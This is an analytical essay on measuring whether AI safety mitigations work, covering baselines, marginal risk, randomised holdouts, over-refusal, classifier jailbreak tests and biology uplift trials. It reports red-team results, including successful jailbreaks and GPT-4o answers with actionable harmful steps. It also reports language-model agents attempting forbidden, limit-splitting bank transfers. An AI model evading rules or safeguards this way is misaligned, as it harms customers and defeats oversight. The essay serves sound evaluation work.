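An evaluator who counts only completed harm can miss a mitigation's success. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 scams with a chatbot's help in one year and complete 100, then attempt 3,000 the next year and again complete 100. The number of victims hasn't changed, but the success rate has fallen from 10% to 3.3%, so the safeguards may have prevented a large increase. If attempts instead fall to 500 and criminals still complete 100, the safeguards may have deterred only people who were unlikely to succeed.

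Attempts are also more numerous, so counting them gives a clearer answer sooner. Chance alone could easily move a count of 100 by 20% either way, but a count of 3,000 by only about 4%. Deciding what counts as one attempt is difficult, however. A scammer who rewords a refused request 50 times has made 50 requests but attempted one scam, so a stricter filter could increase requests without any increase in scammers. Counting people or schemes is better where possible.

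Measuring what an AI agent attempts can reveal a problem that a safeguard is hiding. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave language models control of simulated bank accounts and told them not to transfer more than $1,000 at a time or split payments to get round the limit. In scenarios that required arithmetic, one model, Llama 3.1, attempted forbidden transfers 82% of the time when software blocked them. When the software let them through, it completed a violation 41% of the time.

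The models in this experiment are old, so the percentages may not apply to current agents. But because the blocks stopped the forbidden transfers they caught, anyone who counted only completed transfers would have thought the model was obeying the rule. Attempted transfers show how much the bank relies on the blocks, which matters if it switches them off or an agent finds a way round them. Completed transfers are still the better measure of what customers lost.

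### Measuring the costs

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on any test that counted only harmful answers. An evaluation therefore also needs to measure the mitigation's downsides, including how many legitimate users it turns away. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The person may be planning a celebration, doing a school project or building a bomb, and a refusal would withhold the answer in all three cases.

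Suppose a filter prevents 20 scams a month that would have cost the victims $5,000 each, a total of $100,000. If it also blocks 50,000 legitimate requests in the same month, it does more good than harm only if the average wrong refusal costs the user less than $2. The cost might be lower than that for someone who wants a joke about phishing, but higher for a small bank that needs training material for its staff. A company could estimate the average by reading a random sample of blocked requests and asking some of the users what they did instead.

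A safety mitigation can itself cause harm. A teenager who knows that a chatbot may alert a parent might stop mentioning suicide to it, and an alert could endanger a teenager whose parent is violent. If the company counts only the alerts it sends, it can't distinguish a teenager who has stopped confiding in the chatbot from one who has recovered.

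## Compared with what should a mitigation be judged?

A company that has chosen an outcome still has to decide what to compare it with. Suppose 1,000 people want to commit fraud, and 100 of them would succeed without any AI. If the company's chatbot answers every request, 160 succeed. The company then adds a filter, and the number falls to 112 if the fraudsters have no other AI, but only to 150 if a rival chatbot will help them.

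The unguarded chatbot added 60 frauds. The filter prevents 48 of those (80%) when there is no alternative, and 10 (17%) when there is one. R is calculated as a share of all 160 frauds, which gives reductions of 30% and 6%. A company with no rivals could truthfully announce either 80% or 30%, so readers need to know which total the percentage is based on.

The formula R = r(1 − s) also works for the added frauds alone. Here r is 0.8, and the rival raises s from zero to about 0.79, meaning that nearly four-fifths of the frauds the filter would have stopped go ahead with the rival's help.

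### What each baseline can answer

| Baseline | Question | Answer in the fraud example |
|---|---|---|
| The same model without the filter | How much fraud does the filter prevent? | 48 frauds without a rival, 10 with one |
| The company's previous model | Did the new release make things worse? | 4 more frauds, if 108 people succeeded with the old model and there is no rival |
| No AI at all | How much fraud has AI added? | 12 frauds without a rival, 50 with one |
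| Other available AI | What does this product add to what people could already do? | 5 frauds, if 145 people would succeed with the rival alone |
| A human doing the same job | Is the AI safer than the person it replaces? | None, because the chatbot isn't replacing anyone |

Only the comparison in the first row measures the mitigation's effect. A comparison with the previous model mixes the filter's effect with everything else that changed, so a much more capable model with a much better filter might look almost the same as its predecessor. That comparison is still useful to someone deciding whether to release the new model.

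The no-AI baseline is the natural one for a government that wants to know how much harm AI does overall. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses this baseline, first estimating each step of a harmful scenario without language models from historical frequencies, past incidents and expert judgement, and then estimating what the models add. The baseline gets harder to estimate every year, because banks, police and criminals have changed since the period the historical frequencies cover.

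A human baseline makes sense when AI takes over somebody's work. If callers trick a bank's AI agent into an improper refund in 2 calls out of 1,000, and they used to trick human clerks in 5, the bank is better off with the AI. But the AI's filter may have contributed nothing to the lower rate.

### The case for marginal risk

Much of the argument over baselines began with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers can't recall them or monitor how people use them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued that people should judge such models by their marginal risk, the risk they add beyond closed models or older tools such as web search. If a model only repeats biology already on Wikipedia, withholding it loses the model's benefits without hindering a would-be terrorist.

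The framework from Kapoor and colleagues has six steps. An analyst specifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then describes the existing risk and defences. Next, the analyst presents evidence that the model adds to the risk and assesses how easily society could defend against the added risk. Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six incomplete. Those six studies could not show that open models had increased the risks, but this doesn't mean the risks were low.

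The framework doesn't always favour release. Under it, the marginal risk from automated detection of software vulnerabilities was low, since attackers already had tools for that and defenders could use the models too. The marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people was considerable. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but an open model adapted for the purpose lets people with no skill produce them.

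These judgements about marginal risk go out of date, so each needs a date as well as a baseline. The one on vulnerabilities covered models from early 2024. By August 2026, an OpenAI model had come near the company's "critical" threshold for cyber capabilities, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) supports using marginal risk for harms that AI worsens rather than creates, but says the increase must be measured in absolute terms, not as a percentage, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

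### When every company uses its rivals

Comparing each new model with those already available is risky because the baseline can rise with every release. Suppose a company may release a model if it leads to at most 10% more successful frauds than the best model already available. Five releases in a row that each add 8% would all pass, but together they would raise the number of successful frauds from 100 to 147.

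*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers use baselines inconsistently. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI, for example by allowing only the technology of 2023, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the riskiest models already on the market. The paper recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls marginal risk useful but warns of a "slippery slope", because some widely available models already lack enough safeguards. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) still listed the lack of a shared baseline among the field's unsolved problems in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

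Some critics reject the concept of marginal risk altogether. The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* compares AI companies to a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The analogy is a good argument against misusing marginal risk, but not against the concept itself. If ten other laboratories were equally careless, the chance of a pandemic in a given month would be 9.6% without this one and 10.5% with it. Its marginal risk would still be about 0.9 percentage points, so the existence of the others would hardly excuse it.

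Rivals substantially lower a company's marginal risk only when they would cause the same harm if the company didn't. This is plausible for fraud, because a fraudster needs only one chatbot that will help. It is also true when the risks are very high. If three companies each had an independent 80% chance of causing the same catastrophe, the total risk would be 99.2%, and removing one company would reduce it only to 96%. Each company could then correctly say that it added only about 3 percentage points, even though a catastrophe would be almost certain.

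The assumption that people would otherwise suffer the same harm from a rival's model is mostly false for accidents. A suicidal teenager who gets a dangerous reply from a chatbot did not choose it for being the most likely to give one. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point out that this kind of harm grows with the number of people exposed, so a company that weakens its protections to match a rival's increases the total number of people harmed.

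Even for deliberate misuse, they doubt that switching is as easy as companies may assume. Criminals might not know that a rival's model is more helpful, or might find an open-weight model hard to set up. They might also do better with two models than with either alone. These are reasons to measure s rather than assume it is close to 1.

Even if s really is 1, measuring a filter's effect only while a rival has no filter can mislead. Suppose two companies have equally capable chatbots, and fraudsters go to whichever has no filter. Adding a filter to only one chatbot prevents nothing, so each company can conclude that filters are pointless, but adding filters to both prevents 48 frauds. Each company should therefore also report the effect it would expect if its rival had a similar filter. A regulator needs that figure when deciding whether to require filters from everyone.

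### What companies' frameworks allow

At least six of the 13 organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors, according to Williams and colleagues. Meta's thresholds depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the catastrophe would not occur without that model. On a literal reading, two equally dangerous models would both pass, because the catastrophe could occur without either one as long as the other existed.

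OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has had a section on marginal risk since April 2025. If a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that reducing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the reduction and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared.

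The conditions are better than nothing, and the last one limits how far OpenAI could lower its safeguards in response to a rival. But OpenAI would have to know how capable the rival's model is and how well its safeguards work, including any the rival keeps secret. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably assess even their own mitigations. A company under commercial pressure might also find it easy to believe that its rivals are careless. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so the clause may change.

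Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The current version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says that it can't commit to the latter unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace.

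The policy does place some limits on convenient arguments from marginal risk. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the total. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with other developers, it must publish that comparison, along with what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, its board and a separate trust must approve the decision, as well as its chief executive. One of the policy's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons gives, as an example, a baseline that stays fixed when rivals release stronger models, namely a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

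GovAI says in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments a company won't follow, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. Both points seem right. Publishing the absolute risk alongside the marginal risk lets outsiders notice if companies keep weakening their commitments in response to one another, though it doesn't stop them from doing so.

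Supporters of open models have a different reason to compare models with the frontier. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would require the most intensive testing for open-weight releases that exceed the best closed models, and lighter measures for those well below them. This concentrates testing on models that add new capabilities. However, a model well below next year's frontier could be more dangerous than anything available today, so the lighter tier should also have a fixed capability limit.

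### Testing a model before and after mitigation

A company can test the same model with and without its safeguards before anyone outside the company uses it. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should always report both results. The test without safeguards, which may require a version specially trained never to refuse, estimates what an attacker could do after jailbreaking or stealing the model. The test with safeguards estimates what an attacker could do through the ordinary product.

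Either result can mislead on its own. A model that answers every question about nerve agents may be harmless if it has no useful knowledge of them, although the company should fix its refusals before releasing a more knowledgeable successor. The safest model has little such knowledge and refuses anyway. A model that has extensive knowledge but nearly always refuses may be suitable for a monitored service but not for public download. If it often answers, the company shouldn't release it in any form until it has better safeguards.

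In early 2025, companies rarely published results for a model both with and without its safeguards. OpenAI did so for o1. Anthropic reported on a "low-refusal" version without defining the term, and Google tested only the model with its safeguards. Meta said it had found no meaningful uplift from Llama 3.1 but didn't say which version it had tested.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with four now-outdated models. The researchers used harmless chemistry questions to estimate the models' dangerous knowledge, then rewrote those questions as requests from someone trying to build a weapon. GPT-4o and o1 both got 70% to 75% of the questions right, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. A test of knowledge alone would have missed that difference. The researchers had no access to versions without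 safeguards, so they could show how to combine the two kinds of result but could not compare each model before and after mitigation.

With a true baseline, an evaluator could calculate r, the share of harmful help that the safeguards remove, under test conditions. If the unguarded model completes 60% of a set of harmful tasks and the guarded one completes 12%, the safeguards removed 80% of the help. The 60% is a baseline for the model's behaviour, but it doesn't include what real users would have done after a refusal.

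### Finding a baseline in a live product

The most convincing way to include those users is a randomised holdout. The company gives a new safeguard to most users and withholds it from a small group chosen at random, then compares harm in the two groups. Because the choice is random, the groups should differ only by chance in everything else, including the share of members who are criminals and how many rival chatbots members know about.

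The groups have to be large when harm is rare. If one user in 10,000 defrauds somebody and the safeguard prevents a fifth of those frauds, the company needs about 3.5 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The largest chatbots have enough users for this, but few companies could find out what happened to all the victims. A company could use a smaller sample by restricting the study to accounts with some earlier sign of fraud.

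A holdout comparison can also be biased when one person has accounts in both groups. A fraudster with ten accounts will soon discover which one has no filter and use only that one. Fraud then moves from the filtered group to the holdout, so the difference between the groups exaggerates the filter's effect. Assigning whole payment cards, organisations or regions instead of accounts reduces this problem but leaves fewer independent units to compare.

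In a staggered rollout, everyone gets the safeguard, but at different times. Users who are still waiting provide the baseline for those who already have it. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers releasing powerful models in stages, for example to verified businesses first, then to researchers, and eventually to the public. These groups make poor baselines for each other because verified businesses probably commit less fraud than the public. A developer could fix this by choosing at random which members of the public get a new safeguard first.

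Where random assignment is impossible, an evaluator can use difference-in-differences, the method used in studies of street cameras that compare areas with cameras to control areas. Suppose a filter launches in one country, and frauds per million users there fall from 50 to 45. In a similar country without the filter, they rise from 40 to 44. If the first country would also have had 4 more frauds per million without the filter, the baseline is 54 and the filter prevented 9 per million. If it would have had 10% more, the baseline is 55 and the filter prevented 10 per million. Both estimates assume that the two countries would have followed the same trend without the filter. The evaluator can partly check this by seeing whether they did so in earlier months.

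An interrupted time series needs only one group. The evaluator projects the trend from before the launch and compares what happened with the projection. If the monthly number of frauds had been falling by 2 each month and was 76 at launch, the projection for six months later is 64. If the actual figure is 58, the filter is preventing 6 frauds a month, whereas a before-and-after comparison would put the reduction at 18. The method depends on a long run of earlier figures, partly to guard against regression to the mean, and on nothing else that affects fraud changing at the same time.

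AI companies usually change other things at the same time as they introduce a mitigation. A company might launch a new model, a new filter and a new rule for banning accounts in the same week. If the model adds 10 frauds and the filter prevents 20, the total falls by only 10, which makes the filter look half as effective as it is. The company can separate the effects of two changes by randomly dividing users into four groups that receive neither change, only the first, only the second or both. This also shows whether the filter works less well on the new model. Three changes would need eight groups, so it is often easier to launch them a few weeks apart and record the date of each launch.

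### Withholding a safeguard

A holdout deliberately leaves some people less protected. In the example above, 3.5 million users without the filter would commit about 350 frauds instead of 280, so 70 more people would lose money because of the experiment. Most of these victims would never have used the chatbot or agreed to take part. But a filter with that effect would prevent about 20,000 frauds among a billion users, and a company that never tests its filters may rely for years on one that does nothing.

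Doctors face the same difficulty. The researchers in the heart drug trial could justify giving some patients a placebo because nobody yet knew whether the drugs saved lives. An AI company can use that justification only while there is real doubt about whether a safeguard works, and the justification weakens as the possible harm gets worse. Withholding an unproven spam filter for a month seems acceptable, but no company should switch off its protections against biological weapons for a random sample of the public to test them.

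Between these extremes, a company can often avoid leaving anyone without a safeguard. It can compare a new filter with the old one, or randomise only the borderline requests that its reviewers disagree about. It can also compare users who scored just above the threshold for a ban with users who scored just below it, since the two groups should be very similar and the company was going to treat them differently anyway. When it does withhold a safeguard, people outside the product team should approve the plan and decide in advance how much extra harm would end the experiment early.

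### A baseline that changed during the experiment

Random assignment doesn't guarantee that the comparison group represents normal conditions. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual Facebook feed of consenting users with one that showed the newest posts first, for three months around the 2020 American election. A comparison group kept the usual feed, in which an algorithm chooses what to show. The chronological feed made people spend less time on Facebook and see more content from untrustworthy sources, but had no significant effect on their political polarisation.

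Meta, which owns Facebook, had introduced emergency measures around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, and these changed the algorithm that the comparison group was using. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation. Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, estimated that the measures reduced views of misinformation by at least 24%.

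Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the news in the ordinary feed is untrustworthy, the emergency measures cut this to 7.5%, and the chronological feed has 9%. The chronological feed then has a fifth more untrustworthy news than the feed people had during the experiment, but a tenth less than the ordinary feed. It is uncertain whether the real figures would reverse in this way. The experiment is still a sound comparison between a chronological feed and Facebook's feed as it was in late 2020, and Bagchi and colleagues object to a broader reading of it.

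An AI company could easily make the same mistake. If it tests a new filter during an emergency, when its staff are already banning suspicious accounts in every group, the filter may appear to add little. Keeping the comparison group's version of the product fixed would prevent this. If safety makes that impossible, the company should publish what changed and when.

### Robotaxis and human drivers

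Waymo, which runs taxis without human drivers, publishes an unusually complete comparison. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) states three things that safety claims about chatbots usually leave out: the outcomes, the exposure and the baseline. The outcomes are crashes of various kinds, including those with any reported injury and those with a serious one. The exposure is the 56.7 million miles the cars drove with nobody behind the wheel, up to January 2025. The baseline is the crash rate of people driving ordinary passenger vehicles in the same areas and on similar roads.

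Compared with that baseline, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. An outsider can dispute these figures in detail because the method is public. For example, the researchers adjust the human rate for minor injuries upwards because people don't report every crash to the police. If 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported, an 80% reduction against the adjusted rate would still be a 71% reduction against the police figures alone, so the adjustment would account for only part of the benefit.

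Deaths are harder to assess because American drivers kill roughly one person every 80 million miles, so even an average driver would probably have killed nobody over the distance in the study. Waymo keeps updating its figures as its cars cover more miles.

Most of the remaining disagreement is about which human drivers to compare robotaxis with. An average across all drivers includes some who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and some in old cars without automatic braking. A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis can reasonably compare them with the drivers already on its streets. Someone choosing between a robotaxi and a sober professional in a new car needs a stricter baseline, and Waymo's advantage over that driver is probably smaller.

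Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, tested part of this objection using insurance claims from 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving. Waymo had 92% fewer claims for bodily injury than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models with modern safety features. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference. The study doesn't settle how Waymo compares with careful drivers, because the group with newer cars still includes drunk drivers. Neither study covers passengers who would otherwise have taken a train, and for them the right comparison is the train.

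## Do refusals reduce harm?

Nobody seems to have published a comparison for refusals as complete as Waymo's. Tests with harmful prompts show how often a model refuses, and separate experiments with volunteers show how much a model helps people when it doesn't refuse. To estimate how much harm refusals prevent, an evaluator needs both, along with some idea of what people do after a refusal.

### How researchers score refusals

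In a refusal test, researchers send a model a set of harmful requests, and a judge, usually another language model, decides whether each response complies. The share that do is the compliance rate. Researchers should also send harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a nurse's question about fatal doses, and measure the over-refusal rate, which is the share of them that the model refuses.

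A model's refusal rate can vary widely with the choice of test requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without extra safeguards, blocked only 14% of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. If the same model refused 98% of plainly worded harmful requests, it would refuse 90% of the prompts in a test where one in ten is a jailbreak, but only 56% in a test where half are. Neither figure shows how often the model refuses real attackers, unless their requests include the same share of jailbreaks.

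A company can always lower the compliance rate by making its model more cautious, so that rate means little without the over-refusal rate. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all questions about biology and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic said at the launch that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that some of the requests they caught were harmless. Anthropic later retrained the biology classifier, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut diverted biology questions by about 85% in testing. For dangerous questions, it says only that the new classifier would still "generally trigger". The update was probably a big improvement for nurses and students, but an outsider can't tell whether it also let more dangerous answers through.

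A model can also do well at accepting harmless requests and badly at handling harmful ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The safety instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website improved those answers, so a test of the model without them would give a different score from a test of the product.

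### Forty per cent or none

The choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of requests. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) used a group of small language models to generate 225 attacks on each of two larger ones, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The attacks were attempts to get instructions for explosives, a phishing email or help breaking into a computer. An AI judge scored how fully each answer engaged with the request. By this conventional measure, the attacks succeeded 61% of the time against GPT-4o and 40% of the time against Claude.

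One of the researchers then read every answer that the judge had counted as a success, looking for concrete steps someone could follow to cause harm. Of GPT-4o's 137 answers, 103 contained such steps, which is 46% of all the attacks. None of Claude's 90 answers did. Some were well-structured refusals, and others reinterpreted the request as something harmless. A buyer who rejected any model with a jailbreak rate above 30% would have rejected both models without noticing this difference.

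The difference between the models is more certain than the zero. Only one person read the answers, once, and kept no record of the individual decisions. That person also didn't read the 135 Claude answers that the AI judge had scored as failures, so the true figure could be higher than zero. Riegler and colleagues call this conservative, but missing a harmful answer would make the conventional measure look more exaggerated than it is.

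They also had three automated graders apply a published scoring guide to the answers. These graders rated between 1.9% and 11.6% of Claude's answers as harmful. Two of them rated 43% and 44% of GPT-4o's answers as harmful, close to the human figure. The third, an Anthropic model, rated only 14% of GPT-4o's answers as harmful, but it declined to score 41 of them, mostly about explosives. All three rated GPT-4o's answers as harmful more often than Claude's.

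Much of the disagreement over Claude arises because there is no agreed definition of usable harm. Almost any fluent phishing email is usable, whereas instructions for making an explosive can be long, detailed and wrong. An answer that leaves out one step might be useless to a beginner but sufficient for a chemist. Evaluators could publish their definition, have at least two people apply it independently, and report how often they agree. Both models in the study are now old, so its percentages are weak evidence about current products, but the problem with the judge could easily affect tests of newer models.

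### Classifiers that block dangerous answers

Companies also use classifiers to block dangerous exchanges, and Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for its own. Its Constitutional Classifiers are based on a list of plain-language rules about what is allowed. A language model uses the rules to write examples of harmful and harmless conversations, and the classifiers learn from these. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original design, in which one classifier checks the user's request and a second checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it midway.

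Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 to find a universal jailbreak for a prototype safeguard, meaning a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody found one in more than 3,000 hours of trying. An answer counted only if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give, which is a better test than whether it sounds cooperative.

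Anthropic's prototype classifiers refused too many harmless questions to be practical, so the company built a more permissive version and tested it on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. The share that succeeded fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. The best-known results come from two different systems, since the 3,000 hours of human testing were on the prototype and the low over-refusal rate is for the later version. When Anthropic then challenged the public to break a classifier-guarded model, one entrant found a universal jailbreak within a week.

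*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, in which a probe that uses very little compute monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier. That classifier evaluates each answer together with the request that led to it.

| | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Human testing | More than 3,000 hours on the prototype, then about 3,700 in the public challenge | About 1,700 hours |
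| Universal jailbreaks found | None in the prototype, one in the public challenge | None |
| Result against attacks | Success rate cut from 86% to 4.4% on computer-generated prompts | One serious flaw found in about 198,000 human attempts |
| Refusals in real traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% of queries |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |

The fall in cost is convincingly large, but the improvement in security is less certain. Testers found 13 serious flaws in the older design in 695,000 attempts. If the new system had flaws at the same rate, and attempts were independent, testers would still have about a 12% chance of finding no more than one in 198,000 attempts. The result also depends on who does the testing. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate version, but experts outside the programme later found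 some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But in their own comparison, Cunningham and colleagues put the older design's refusal rate at 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. Two intermediate versions refused less often than the final one. The 0.05% covers all queries, including any that the system was right to refuse, so the rate of wrong refusals may be lower.

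Even an accurate block rate covers only the conversations the classifier screens. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not cover its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors are probably less likely than strangers to want a biological weapon. But if a tenth of all dangerous requests went unscreened, a classifier that blocked 95% of the rest would stop about 86% overall.

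Block rates can also understate how much refusals reduce harm, because a jailbreak that succeeds may make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32% and 49% under two kinds of attack.

### How an uplift trial works

A block rate shows how much dangerous help a safeguard removes, but not how much that help was worth to the person asking. Researchers measure this with an uplift trial, which usually has five steps:

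1. They recruit people who resemble the attackers they are worried about, such as novices with no laboratory training.
2. They randomly assign each person to use either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model.
3. They set a task that needs similar skills to the harmful one but is safe to carry out.
4. Graders who don't know which group each person was in decide who succeeded.
5. They compare the two success rates.

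*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes a harmful capability uplift ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. If 10% of people succeed without the model and 20% with it, the ratio is 2. If people succeed only with the model, the ratio is infinite, which the framework treats as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. It adds a third condition, in which the AI works alone, to show whether the human contributed anything.

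A trial should report both groups' success rates and their ratio, and it needs to be large. The framework recommends enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, such as a ratio of 5. It also warns against treating a non-significant result as evidence of safety, because a small trial can easily miss a dangerous effect. Many trials have been too small. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) found a human uplift trial at only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic, whose trial had groups of eight to ten people.

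Most public trials before 2025 tested whether people could find information or plan a procedure on paper (e.g. Soice et al., 2023; Mouton et al., 2024; Patwardhan et al., 2024). The models they used are far behind today's, and a beginner with a good plan may still be unable to carry it out.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to work on harmless versions of the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The novices received no instructions beyond the goal of each task. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

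Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no sign that AI helped people finish, but so few people in either group succeeded that it could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

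Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the easiest core task, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated an uplift ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, a fivefold average uplift looks unlikely for novices using the models of mid-2025.

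Results on computer-based tasks were very different. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Novices with access to several models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had attempted. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of the models.

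The two trials are compatible, because knowing the right answer is only part of laboratory work. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique after seeing somebody do it. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that relying on the need for such practical knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. A trial's average result can hide determined people like him, who matter most, though making explosives may be a poor guide to growing viruses. The laboratory trial suggests that AI gives typical beginners a modest uplift, but it can't rule out a large one for an unusually capable or persistent person.

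### Developers' own trials

Developers have tested newer models, but with fewer people. In a trial of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training to write a full protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders counted errors that would make the procedure fail, out of a possible 18. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, compared with 6.6 for the 10 using an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic says the Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than a group of six who had only the internet.

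The study's written results give averages without uncertainty intervals, and the groups were so small that the size of the improvement is very uncertain. No participant produced a complete protocol, and even a working one would have been hard to carry out.

For the next model, Mythos 5, Anthropic had five teams of three non-experts plan a biological catastrophe on paper. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. Such self-reports are weak evidence. In the laboratory trial, the AI group's belief that the models were helping fell between weeks two and eight, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

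### The most that refusals can prevent

A refusal can take away only the help that the model would have given. Let N be the number of people who attempt some harm, p1 their success rate with an unguarded model, and p0 their success rate without AI. Even perfect refusals can prevent at most

N(p1 − p0)

successes. If people who are refused find part of the same help elsewhere, their success rate is some higher figure q, and the ceiling falls to N(p1 − q). A safeguard that removes only a share r of the model's dangerous help prevents roughly r times that.

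The figures from the laboratory trial illustrate this, although its task, growing cells, is harmless. If the difference between the groups was real, about 69 of every 100 novices would succeed with the models and 55 without them. A perfect refusal system would stop about 14 people, and the other 55 would still succeed. If rival models supplied half of the missing help, it would stop only about 7. A system with an r of 0.95 would then stop slightly fewer, about a tenth of those who would otherwise succeed.

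The trials may overstate this ceiling because the control group in the laboratory had no AI, and Anthropic measures uplift for its Mythos models against the tools of 2023. Someone Claude refuses today can try a rival model, so q is probably higher than p0.

Anthropic itself supplies a substitute for Fable 5. When the biology classifier triggers, the user gets an answer from Opus 5, a less capable model, so the block can prevent only the harm that somebody could do with Fable 5 but not with Opus 5. That may be the right amount to block, because it targets the new capability and still gives a student an answer. Anthropic has also proposed a scale for rating cyber jailbreaks that takes substitutes into account. As Riegler and colleagues describe it, a jailbreak scores zero when a public tool could produce an equivalent result.

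| Quantity | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift from an unguarded model | The laboratory and computer-based trials, and smaller ones for newer models | Measured imprecisely, on safe tasks |
| Share of dangerous help that refusals remove (r) | Jailbreak tests, such as the fall from 86% to 4.4% | Measured in tests, not among real attackers |
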